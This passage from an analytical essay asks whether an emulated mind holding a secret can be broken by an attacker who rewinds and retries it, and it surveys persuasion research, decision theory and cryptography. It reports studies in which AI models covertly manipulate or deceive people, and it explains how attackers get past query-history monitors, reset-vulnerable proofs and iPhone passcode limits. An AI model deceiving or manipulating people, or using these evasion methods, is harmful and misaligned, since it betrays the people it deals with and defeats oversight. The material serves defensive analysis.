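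A human interrogator working at natural speed would need about 42 hours, or a working week, to hold 500 five-minute conversations. The 10¹⁰ straight runs would take 95,000 years, so the attacker would need software to conduct the conversations and judge the replies. Every mistake in judging would waste runs.

A surrogate becomes more useful as each attempt on the emulation takes more resources. Suppose a surrogate's predictions of how speeches affect the treasurer have a correlation of 0.5 with the actual effects, and both follow a bell curve. The attacker tests a million speeches on the surrogate and tries the best thousand on the emulation. The most effective of these would be about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean in its effect on the treasurer. The best of a thousand speeches chosen at random would be about 3.2 above, and the best of a million tried on the emulation itself about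 4.9. A fairly poor model of the treasurer would therefore provide most of the benefit of a million attempts with only a thousand, and the attacker wouldn't need to rewind anything while testing speeches on the surrogate.

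## How far people can be moved

If no conversation would get the passphrase out of the treasurer, an attacker who can rewind will fail on every attempt. How many people would never give up a secret, and which secrets they would keep, are questions for psychology. Nobody can restore a living person to an earlier state, so the evidence is indirect. Most of it comes from experiments in which someone tried once to change a stranger's mind, but a few researchers have come closer to rewinding and retrying by letting a program practise first.

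### Practising on imitation players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people in three simple computer games. For each game, they recorded people playing normally and trained a small neural network to imitate them by predicting a player's next move from the moves and rewards so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this imitation player before trying it on new people. An attacker who rehearses on a surrogate model of the treasurer would do much the same.

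In the first game, a player repeatedly chooses between two squares and after each choice sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides which squares will pay. It must place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole game, and it tries to make the player favour one of them, the target. With an imitation trained on 484 people, the adversary got 157 new players to choose the target 70 per cent of the time. Against the imitation itself, the figure was 76 per cent.

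The adversary did this by placing rewards on the other square when players were unlikely to choose it, such as after they had settled on the target. Some players tended to try the other square, get nothing and go straight back, so the adversary placed a reward there one round too late.

An adversary was much less effective against a kind of player it hadn't practised on. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one against a standard learning algorithm, and it got that algorithm to choose the target 73 per cent of the time. It managed 58 per cent against the imitation person, and the adversary trained for people managed 55 per cent against the algorithm. A surrogate that imitates people in general might likewise be a poor guide to an unusual treasurer.

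The second game tests self-control. Players see 350 shapes and must press the space bar for nine shapes in ten but not for the rest. This adversary could only rearrange the shapes and received no information about how the player was doing. It moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people make mistakes more often. The 139 people who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

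The third game tests trust. In each of ten rounds, the player receives 20 units of money and can hand any part of it to a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to give back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary to earn as much as possible, it began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once players trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. A second version, trained to equalize the two sides' earnings, narrowed the gap between them.

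The effect was large in the first game, but players had no reason to care which square they chose. In the second game they were trying to avoid mistakes, and the adversary added only about two errors in 350 rounds, though it couldn't see their responses. The treasurer cares about protecting the passphrase, so the second game is a better comparison than the first. The third game resembles a confidence trick, but a player could lose at most two dollars.

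But the imitation players had at most ten artificial neurons each and described people in general. A copy of the treasurer would predict the treasurer far better. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their imitations may predict badly in situations that ordinary players never reach, and an adversary may push players into those situations. They suggest trying the adversary on people, retraining the imitation on the results, and repeating. An attacker who rehearses on the emulation itself wouldn't have this problem, because its responses are the treasurer's own, however strange the situation.

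### Searching on a living brain

In 2019, two groups searched for pictures that would excite chosen neurons in the visual cortex of living macaque monkeys. Carlos Ponce and colleagues used the neurons' responses to guide the search directly, a method that Xiao and Kreiman's *XDream* (2020) evaluates. A generative network turns lists of numbers into pictures, an electrode records how strongly the neuron fires in response to each picture, and a genetic algorithm combines and varies the lists behind the best pictures to make the next batch. The resulting pictures excited the neurons more than large numbers of photographs did.

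Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo instead designed pictures using a surrogate, an artificial network that predicts how neurons in one visual area respond. When they showed these pictures to monkeys, the real neurons fired above their naturally occurring levels. Both ways of searching a classifier therefore also work on living neurons.

The implications for decisions are much less clear. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes how a single visual neuron might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Exciting such a neuron doesn't make the monkey see any of these things, let alone act on them. Searching for a picture is also easier than searching for a passphrase, because any increase in firing counts as progress and some picture must produce the highest rate. The treasurer, unlike the neuron, has a secret to keep, and will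 reveal it only past a threshold that even the best possible conversation might not reach.

Altered pictures can also change what people report seeing. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, people looked at two faintly altered copies of a photograph, one of them altered, for example, to look like a cat to artificial networks. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people picked that one more often than chance. But such alterations affect machines far more than people.

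Even these modest effects depend on how the experimenter asks the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined an earlier experiment in which people seemed to agree with a network about pictures made to fool it. The network labelled one picture, which contains a fluorescent orange curve, as a volcano. The new experiment let people choose between "volcano" and other things that might share that feature, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With such plausible alternatives, people agreed with the network much less. The thousands of queries that are enough to fool a classifier completely may therefore be a poor guide to how many it would take to fool a person.

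### Changing an opinion

A conversation is closer to what the treasurer would face. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions raised it by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

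Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.4 points.

One of the techniques resembles part of the loop. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted would change their mind most. This added 2.3 points for two openly available models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because their 12 replies were too similar. Hackenburg and colleagues think choosing among more varied replies would probably work better. An attacker with snapshots could try all 12 replies on the treasurer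 and see what happened, instead of relying on a prediction.

The weak effect of personal information is some evidence that the loop wouldn't work well. If everybody had a different weak spot, knowing more about a person should help a persuader a lot. But these models had only a few facts about each participant and one conversation to use them in. An attacker who rewinds can find what works on the treasurer by trial and error, without knowing why it works.

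*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in agreement after one text conversation, relative to a chat about something unrelated.

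| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

Among people who began by opposing a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, so an attacker would probably lose little by making things up.

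Advance warning doesn't seem to make people immune to persuasion. Nature Asia (2025) reported experiments in which voters knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and the findings still suggest that it can sway political views.

There are some signs that the gains level off. If each tenfold increase in computing adds the same 1.6 points, every further point takes more computing than the last. The 43 debaters who came back for coaching spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them and gained only about one point, which may have been due to chance. The 2025 study also cites theories that there are hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, but its experiments didn't find where such a limit lies.

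The changes also fade. A month after conversations with one model in the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained. In the comparison with human experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading wouldn't matter to an attacker who needs to persuade the treasurer for only one minute, but one who wants years of loyal work might have to keep persuading it.

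### Getting people to act

The treasurer's attacker wants an action, and a change of opinion may not produce one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 British adults and had language models ask them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about something else. In the first study, participants also gave an average of eight pence more to the organisation behind the petition.

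Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the conversations' effect on opinions had almost no correlation with their effect on petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An attacker who scored attempts by how far the treasurer seemed to agree might therefore pursue the wrong conversations. The result is also mildly reassuring about a treasurer who firmly opposes giving up the passphrase, since it is easier to get people to act when they are already sympathetic.

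Results were similar when the action cost money. In the last of the experiments with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. These experiments show that a stranger can get a small favour from a substantial minority of people within minutes, but they don't test whether anyone would give up something they had decided to protect.

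Repeated attempts to persuade people who can remember them may add little. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single, openly persuasive conversation. In a hypothetical vote, those shifts would equal 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

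The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade, since 40 per cent of its targets never encountered the subject. But people whose earlier chats had offered more openings got more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open campaign. Users of the altered chatbot were also slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them. An attacker who rewinds can pick the subject and erase any suspicion, so the result is weak evidence that rewinding and retrying would fail.

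### Lies and pressure

Dishonest tactics don't reliably beat ordinary advocacy. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden aim, such as getting somebody to prefer a riskier investment, and in one condition also told it to use tactics such as guilt and fear. In conversations about public policy, 30 per cent of its replies contained such a tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 9 per cent when it had only the hidden aim. Both versions changed more minds than a set of information cards, with no significant difference between the two.

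The results varied by subject, though. With health supplements, only the version explicitly instructed to manipulate was better than the cards at reversing people's preferences. With investments, manipulation helped to strengthen a preference but not to reverse one. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), a trial with 233 participants, likewise found that an AI with a hidden aim moved people towards harmful options, and that adding established manipulation strategies did not increase the harm. Some tactics may work well on a few people without changing these averages much, and an attacker who rewinds could find out which of them work on the treasurer.

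Some deceptions may take days to work. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, volunteers exchanged text messages for a week with two partners, a person and a language model instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that drew on real scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Of the 22 volunteers who finished, ten (46 per cent) agreed to the AI's request and four (18 per cent) to the human's. The sample is tiny, the two partners recommended different apps, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about online relationships. The study is still a useful example of an attempt in which early friendly days make the final request easier. An attacker could save a snapshot of an emulated mind after those days and retry the request from there.

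Pressure can produce much higher rates. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person what appeared to be electric shocks, and 26 continued to the highest voltage. In Milgram's later variations, the number who did so ranged from none, when two experimenters gave contradictory orders, to 37 out of 40, when the volunteer only assisted someone else who gave the shocks. Critics who have studied the archives dispute how many volunteers believed the shocks were real. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70 per cent were ready to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's version.

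One experiment on false confessions came closer to an interrogation. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) told students not to touch one key on a computer, made the computer crash, and accused them of pressing the key. All of them were innocent, but 69 per cent signed a confession and 28 per cent seemed to believe it. Among those who had been typing fast and heard a supposed witness back the accusation, all signed.

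Critics objected that people can easily believe they pressed a key by accident and have little to lose by admitting it. Melissa Russano and colleagues (2005) therefore accused students of cheating on a test, which some of them had done. Without special tactics, 6 per cent of the innocent students confessed. When the interrogator played down the seriousness of the offence and offered a deal, 43 per cent did. Among the guilty students, the same tactics raised the rate from 46 to 87 per cent. The guilty students are the better comparison for the treasurer because they had a real secret and a reason to keep it, though their reason was much weaker than the treasurer's.

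It is less certain how often interviewers can change what someone remembers. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported in 2015 that three interviews led 70 per cent of a group of students to form false memories of committing a crime. Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek reanalysed the data in 2018, separating false memories from false beliefs, and put the rate of false memories at 26 to 30 per cent. The false memories developed from one interview to the next, so an attacker would have to save a snapshot after each successful interview.

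### Many people once, or one person many times

These experiments mostly test each person once, while the attacker wants to try the same person many times. As with attacks on image classifiers, an average success rate doesn't show how much retrying would help. That depends on whether the people who refused would have agreed in a different conversation.

Milgram's variations suggest that many people who refuse in one arrangement would obey in another, at least when an authority gives the orders. Almost nobody obeyed in one variation and almost everybody did in another, so most people must be capable of both. Kassin and Kiechel's students show the same pattern, since only about a third of them signed a confession when they had typed slowly and no witness spoke up. An attacker who could try every arrangement on one person would probably find one that worked.

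The persuasion experiments give some reason to think that a different conversation would often change little. The eight strategies that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues compared in their second study raised petition signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so choosing the best one made only a moderate difference. Skilled persuaders within a group also got very similar results. Perhaps the listener matters much more than what the persuader says. But two strategies with the same average could succeed with entirely different people, and the experiments can't show whether they do, because no participant had the conversation twice from the same starting point.

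Real scams cause large losses, but scammers choose their victims. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, they drop people early if they rarely reply, keep expressing doubts or don't form an emotional bond. An attacker who needs one particular treasurer can't drop the target. Scammers also have thousands of other people to write to, so they have no reason to find out whether the people they dropped were impossible to deceive or could have been won over by a different first message.

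A patient attacker would probably succeed eventually with most people on requests that ask little of them. There is much less evidence about secrets that somebody has firmly decided to keep, because ethics committees don't allow researchers to put people's savings or families at risk. The students questioned about cheating faced only one interrogator on one afternoon, and 13 per cent of the guilty ones still did not confess when both tactics were used.

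## What a mind can do from the inside

Most of the people in those experiments were unprepared for their persuader. An emulation that knows about rewinding can prepare by estimating how likely it is that an attacker is rewinding it, and by adopting rules that work without any memory of earlier runs. It can't watch for repetition, because the attacker starts every conversation from the same state.

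### Counting conversations or callers

Suppose 1,000 people call the treasurer. One is an attacker who rewinds a million times, and the other 999 call once each. That makes 1,000,999 conversations, and about 99.9 per cent of them are the attacker's. If the treasurer cannot tell which conversation it is in, it should be almost certain that it is talking to the attacker.

Now suppose the treasurer expects only one caller, who has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that kind of attacker. Most likely there will be a single, innocent conversation. If the treasurer counts callers, the chance that it is under attack is 0.1 per cent. If it imagines many treasurers in the same position and counts all their conversations, the chance is 99.9 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which figure to believe, usually when debating a puzzle called the Sleeping Beauty problem.

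*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes researchers who put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, giving her a drug in between that resets her beliefs to what they were before the experiment. The problem is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

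One answer is that the probability of heads is a half, since she always knew she would wake up. Elga argues for a third. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so the two tails wakings are equally probable. If she learned instead that it was Monday, heads and tails would be equally probable, because the researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. All three wakings are therefore equally probable, and only one of them happens if the coin lands heads.

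The treasurer reaches the higher figure by the same steps. If it is under attack, the current run is equally likely to be any of the million. If it learned that this was the caller's first conversation, the chance of an attack would be the ordinary 1 in 1,000, which is odds of 1 to 999. Without that information, it must count all million runs instead of only the first, which raises the odds of an attack to a million to 999.

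In a 2001 reply to Elga, the philosopher David Lewis defended a half, because Beauty learns nothing on waking that she didn't already expect. Oddly, if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday, Lewis's Beauty becomes two-thirds confident of heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. A treasurer who reasoned this way would start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack and, on learning that this was the first conversation, lower it to about 1 in a billion. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2006) argues that both camps are mistaken and proposes a hybrid in which Beauty answers a half both before and after learning that it is Monday.

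Betting creates a problem for people who answer a half. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) consider a person in Beauty's position who is offered the same bet each time she wakes. She wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she believes the chance of heads is a half, the bet looks good every time. But after tails she takes it twice and loses $2, so she loses 45 cents per experiment on average. In the same way, an attacker could make the treasurer take a bad bet a million times.

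### Choosing a rule in advance

The treasurer can avoid part of this dispute by choosing a rule before anyone calls and judging it by its overall results. Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is about choosing such a rule. A driver leaving a bar must take the second highway exit to get home. Getting home is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0, and if he misses both exits he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

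If he decides never to exit, he gets 1. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. If he continues past each exit with probability *p*, his average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest when *p* is 2/3, at 4/3.

The problem arises when he reaches an exit and reconsiders his plan. Under that plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he is at the first. If he recalculates the best *p*, assuming that he would use the same value at the other exit, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. He wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing unexpected. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox, but they consider it obvious that he should commit to the original plan.

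In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that the driver's considerations do differ between the bar and the road, but that this isn't an inconsistency. At an exit, he can change only his choice there. If he assumes he follows the plan at the other exit, exiting and continuing both have an expected payoff of 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

The treasurer will feel a similar pull when it considers making a single exception for what looks like a real emergency. If the attacker has staged that emergency in many runs, the treasurer will have the same thought in all of them, and a rule that permits the exception will permit it in every run.

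Suppose that giving the passphrase to an honest caller is worth $1,000 to the company and that a theft costs $500,000. If the treasurer tells anyone with a convincing emergency, the company gains $999,000 from 999 honest callers and loses $500,000 to the attacker, which is better than refusing everybody. If a theft costs $2 million, refusing is better. How often the attacker rewinds doesn't affect either result, because they can steal the money only once, but it would if the harm recurred in every run, as pain does.

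Unlike the driver, the treasurer shouldn't choose at random. If it gave up the passphrase in one conversation in a thousand, it would help about one of the 999 honest callers, and the attacker would almost certainly succeed within 10,000 runs.

### Games in which one player can simulate the other

An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the treasurer knows how the original will respond before dealing with it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a simpler version of this advantage, in games where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn its move.

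Simulation can help both sides. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let a company's AI invest it. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company each gain $25,000, but the company may have told it to steal her money, so she keeps her savings in the bank. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is a stable outcome in which she checks it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company makes the AI honest 93 per cent of the time. Both sides then gain on average.

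Stealing a passphrase is a different kind of game, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in such games, simulation never helps the simulated player. In other games, it can hurt both players. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect the money with a four-letter password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, he will steal the money, so the first refuses to start the business.

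They also show that if simulating leaves the simulator better off on net, the simulator always does it, and the simulated player in effect moves first by committing to a course of action. A treasurer held by an attacker is close to this position, so it can influence the outcome mainly through the policy it already holds when the attacker takes the snapshot. If a backup exists from before the treasurer adopted that policy, the attacker can use it instead.

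Randomness can limit what a simulator gains if the simulator can't predict it. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock, paper and scissors at random with equal odds. An opponent who can predict the robot's random numbers wins every game, but one who learns only the odds gains nothing. The first case corresponds to rewinding with frozen noise, and the second to rewinding with fresh noise. Fresh noise would protect a password that the treasurer hasn't chosen yet, but not a passphrase it already remembers, because that is the same in every run.

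Unpredictability can also destroy trust. In one version of the investment game, an honest deal earns each side $20,000 and theft costs Alice $100,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust a robot that is honest only 84 per cent of the time, so its owner has no reason to make it more honest than that. But her expected gain from the deal is then less than the price of the simulation, so she refuses to take part. An emulation that made itself harder to predict might likewise lose honest partners along with attackers.

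### Possible rules and their costs

A cautious treasurer might refuse to make any serious decision in a single session. This stops an attacker who needs just one careless moment. But an attacker who saves a snapshot after a successful first session can let the treasurer think it over and then retry only the second. The delay mostly adds to the computing the attacker needs, since running the treasurer for a day takes as much as 288 five-minute conversations.

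The delay helps more if the treasurer spends it interacting with the world. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that convincing simulations may become sharply harder to build as an agent interacts more with its surroundings. A program that decides on a donation after reading a list of numbers can't tell a test from reality. If it has to send the money from its owner's bank account, the tester must imitate the bank's website and everything the program could look up there. An attacker would similarly have to fake the treasurer's evening with its sister and the next day's news. The rule also delays the response to real emergencies, and the staff may go unpaid.

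The treasurer could also insist on a fresh fact from outside, such as a signed date from a public service. The signed date would prove that the conversation is happening no earlier than that date, but not that it is the first such conversation, because an attacker can show the same signed date in every run.

A friend is more useful because the friend can remember earlier runs. The treasurer could make up a random phrase and ask the friend to read it back over a channel they both trust. If the attacker has made the emulation's random noise repeat in every run, the treasurer will make up the same phrase each time, and the attacker can replay a recording of the friend. Otherwise the attacker has to return to the friend in every run, and the friend will soon wonder why. A trusted counter outside the attacker's control could also detect the repeated runs. But relying on the friend leaves the treasurer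 helpless whenever the friend is asleep, and it fails if the attacker also has a copy of the friend.

In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, anyone may download and run the fictional emulation LoadBear. He has publicly committed to cooperating only while he can talk freely to at least one of seven named bodies, including the government of Canada, and nobody rewinds him without his consent. This gives owners who want him to work a reason to comply. Before he died, LoadBear also invented passwords by which his copies could recognise one another, but now that his mind is available to download, anyone willing to search it can find them.

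A fixed policy of refusing all threats is meant to make threats useless. If a thousand threats against a copy all fail, an attacker who only wants the passphrase has little reason to threaten the original. The 2023 simulation games support this only in part, because they assume that the simulator always chooses its best response and so never carries out a threat against its own interest. Hurting a copy takes little more effort than running it, and a cruel or stubborn attacker may do it even when threats don't work.

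The policy is also terrible to follow when a threat is real. If someone has kidnapped the treasurer's sister, the treasurer would have to let her die to protect a company's money. Many people would not want to be capable of that, and an attacker who has rehearsed will know which threat makes the treasurer abandon the policy.

The natural defence against an attacker who collects 20 harmless answers is a rule against giving answers that together reveal the secret. Before answering a question, the treasurer would assume that it has already answered every other question it would be willing to answer in its present state. If it would tell one caller whether the account number is odd and another whether it is above 500,000, an attacker can learn both facts. The treasurer could choose one question in advance and answer only that, because repeating the answer reveals nothing new. But it would then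 be of little use to an honest auditor, who needs many answers. It would also have to refuse questions about false account numbers as readily as questions about the real one, or its refusals would identify the real number.

An attacker can also learn from a mind's hesitation over repeated attempts. When LoadBear suspects that someone has tampered with his library, he tries not to show which item made him suspicious. A treasurer who gives every suspicious caller the same refusal gives an attacker less information to use in the next attempt, but an honest caller won't learn what would have satisfied the treasurer.

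The treasurer has to follow all these rules almost perfectly, because a lapse in one conversation out of 10,000 is enough for an attacker who can make tens of thousands of attempts.

### Proofs that survive a reset

Cryptographers have solved a narrower version of the treasurer's problem. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that something is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the prover knows a secret number *x* whose square leaves the remainder *z* when divided by *n*. Everyone knows *z* and *n*, but if *n* is the product of two large primes, finding *x* from them is as hard as finding the primes. The proof works like this:

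1. The prover picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*² after division by *n*.
2. The verifier picks one of two questions at random.
3. If it is the first question, the prover answers with *r*. If it is the second, the prover answers with the remainder of *x* × *r*.
4. The verifier squares the answer and checks that it fits the numbers already sent.

Either answer alone looks like a random number. A cheat who doesn't know *x* can prepare for one question but not both, so their chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

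*Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) shows how a reset breaks this proof. Suppose *n* = 77, *x* = 17 and *z* = 58, which are far too small for real use. The prover picks *r* = 5 and sends 25. The attacker asks the first question and gets 5, then rewinds the prover to the moment after it sent 25 and asks the second question. This time the answer is 8, the remainder when 17 × 5 is divided by 77. The attacker then divides 8 by 5 modulo 77 and gets 17, the secret. Neither run reveals anything by itself, and the prover in each run is unaware of the other.

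Canetti and colleagues were worried about smart cards, many of which a thief can reset by cutting the power. In *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks*, Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues explain that the weakness extends beyond smart cards. Cryptographers say a prover "knows" a secret when a program that can reset the prover could extract it. An attacker who can also reset the prover can therefore always extract the secret from a proof of knowledge.

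The remedy is for the prover to prove something slightly different and derive its random numbers from the conversation itself. The verifier first sends a commitment to its questions, which fixes them without revealing them. The prover feeds this commitment and a secret key into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and uses the output as its randomness. If the attacker rewinds and sends the same commitment, it has to ask the same questions, and the prover gives the same answers. If the attacker commits to different questions, the prover's new random numbers have no useful relation to the old ones. The attacker therefore never gets answers to two different questions about the same *r*.

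Bellare and colleagues also describe a simpler way for a card to identify itself. The verifier sends a random document, and the card signs it with a method that needs neither fresh randomness nor memory, so the same document always gets the same signature. An attacker gains nothing by rewinding the card, because it doesn't rely on remembering what it has signed.

Some of the signing card's defenses also work for a mind. If an emulated treasurer always gives the same answer to the same request, an attacker can't repeat the request until it happens to say yes. The treasurer might use a small program with a secret key to make any random choices it needs. It is safest with rules that would still be sound if it had forgotten every earlier caller.

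But an attacker can vary the question. "The staff need paying tonight" and "the staff must be paid by midnight" are different inputs, and each gives the treasurer another chance to make a mistake. The cryptographic proof can allow this because any one new question has an astronomically small chance of exposing the secret, but nobody can show anything similar for a person. The treasurer could try to judge each request by what it would give away, however the caller words it, but then the attacker would search for wording that hides its purpose.

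An inspector who can be reset has the same difficulty. In *4 Round Resettably Sound Zero Knowledge*, Chung, Ostrovsky and colleagues study dishonest provers who reset the verifier. The verifier again uses a pseudorandom function to derive its random messages from the conversation. Inspectors of a weapons laboratory could likewise derive their choice of rooms to search from the plans their host shows them. If the host reset them and showed the same plans, they would search the same rooms. But a host who can keep resetting them and redrawing the plans, like one who keeps moving the contraband, will probably find a version that keeps them out of the incriminating rooms.

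### Keeping a history

The owner of an image classifier can defend it by remembering past queries, which the treasurer cannot do. The search by Ilyas and colleagues submits fifty nearly identical photographs at every step, which ordinary customers seldom do. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed storing each account's queries in a compressed form that places similar pictures close together. The program measures each new picture's average distance from the nearest stored ones and flags the account if that distance is too small. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts or making their queries less alike. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attackers who adapt their searches in this way can defeat several such defences.

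The emulated treasurer would easily notice a thousand false emergencies that differed by one sentence if it could remember them. But a rewind erases its memory of earlier attempts, so someone outside has to keep a record, and that person won't know about runs on a stolen copy.

The conversation may still contain evidence, because a caller who has had hundreds of attempts will seem oddly well prepared. Suppose one honest caller in a thousand happens to address three of the treasurer's private worries before it mentions them, while a practised attacker always does. Even if the treasurer counts callers and starts from a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack, hearing all three addressed should raise its estimate to about 50 per cent. Old friends will also arouse suspicion, since they know what worries the treasurer. And if the treasurer shows its suspicion, the attacker can rewind and try again while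 seeming less prepared.

Vernor Vinge's novella "The Cookie Monster" (2003) is about emulated minds that keep a record of their past runs even though their owner resets them. Dixie Mae, who has just started in customer support at a technology company, receives an unpleasant email containing details of her childhood that she has never told anyone. She and some colleagues investigate and work out that they are emulations, restarted repeatedly so that they always work with a new employee's enthusiasm. Earlier runs had discovered this too and found a way to leave notes for later ones. The title refers to the cookie, a small file that a website leaves on a visitor's computer to recognise the visitor next time. The notes let each run build on the one before, which is normally the attacker's advantage.

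The notes survive because the owner restores the workers' minds without clearing every place where they can write. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that such aids are unavailable, and a careful attacker would remove them by restoring the surroundings as well. A reset mind also has to decide whether to believe a note. The childhood details persuade Dixie Mae to take the message seriously, but an attacker who had talked to her through enough runs could have learned the same details and used them in a note telling her to trust the next caller.

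## Whether rewinding can be prevented

In February 2016, the FBI said that it could not unlock an iPhone 5c it had recovered from a terrorism suspect. The phone imposed longer and longer waits after wrong passcodes, and its owner could set it to erase everything after ten. Several experts suggested copying the memory chip, guessing a few passcodes, and then restoring the copy. In *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, Skorobogatov (2016) showed that this method works, using parts that cost less than $100, although the FBI's director had told reporters that it didn't.

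The phone kept its count of wrong guesses on the memory chip. Skorobogatov unsoldered the chip, wired it to a connector so he could remove and reinsert it, and saved its contents. He then entered six passcodes, switched the phone off, restored the saved contents to the chip, and switched the phone back on with the count reset. Each cycle took about 90 seconds, so trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 40 hours. Preparing clones of the chip in advance halved the time. Six-digit passcodes would take about three months.

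Skorobogatov's search was crude, since a wrong passcode gave him no clue to the right one. He got past the limit on guesses by restoring the count along with everything else. But he had to make every guess on that phone and couldn't move the data to a faster computer, because unlocking the data requires both the passcode and a key in the phone's main processor that no software can read.

To protect an emulated mind from rewinding, its defenders must ensure that an attacker can run it only through an approved mechanism, and that this mechanism depends on a record the attacker can't restore to an earlier state. Christiano's "plan A" is for emulations to keep physical control of their own machines, in which case they may not need this protection. His secure home is for emulations that can't keep that control.

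### Sealing the mind

The home relies on two kinds of cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The results are also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read them. Obfuscation protects a program instead of its data. Anyone can run an obfuscated program with ordinary inputs and outputs, but they can't see how it works, so the program can contain a secret key and use it without revealing it.

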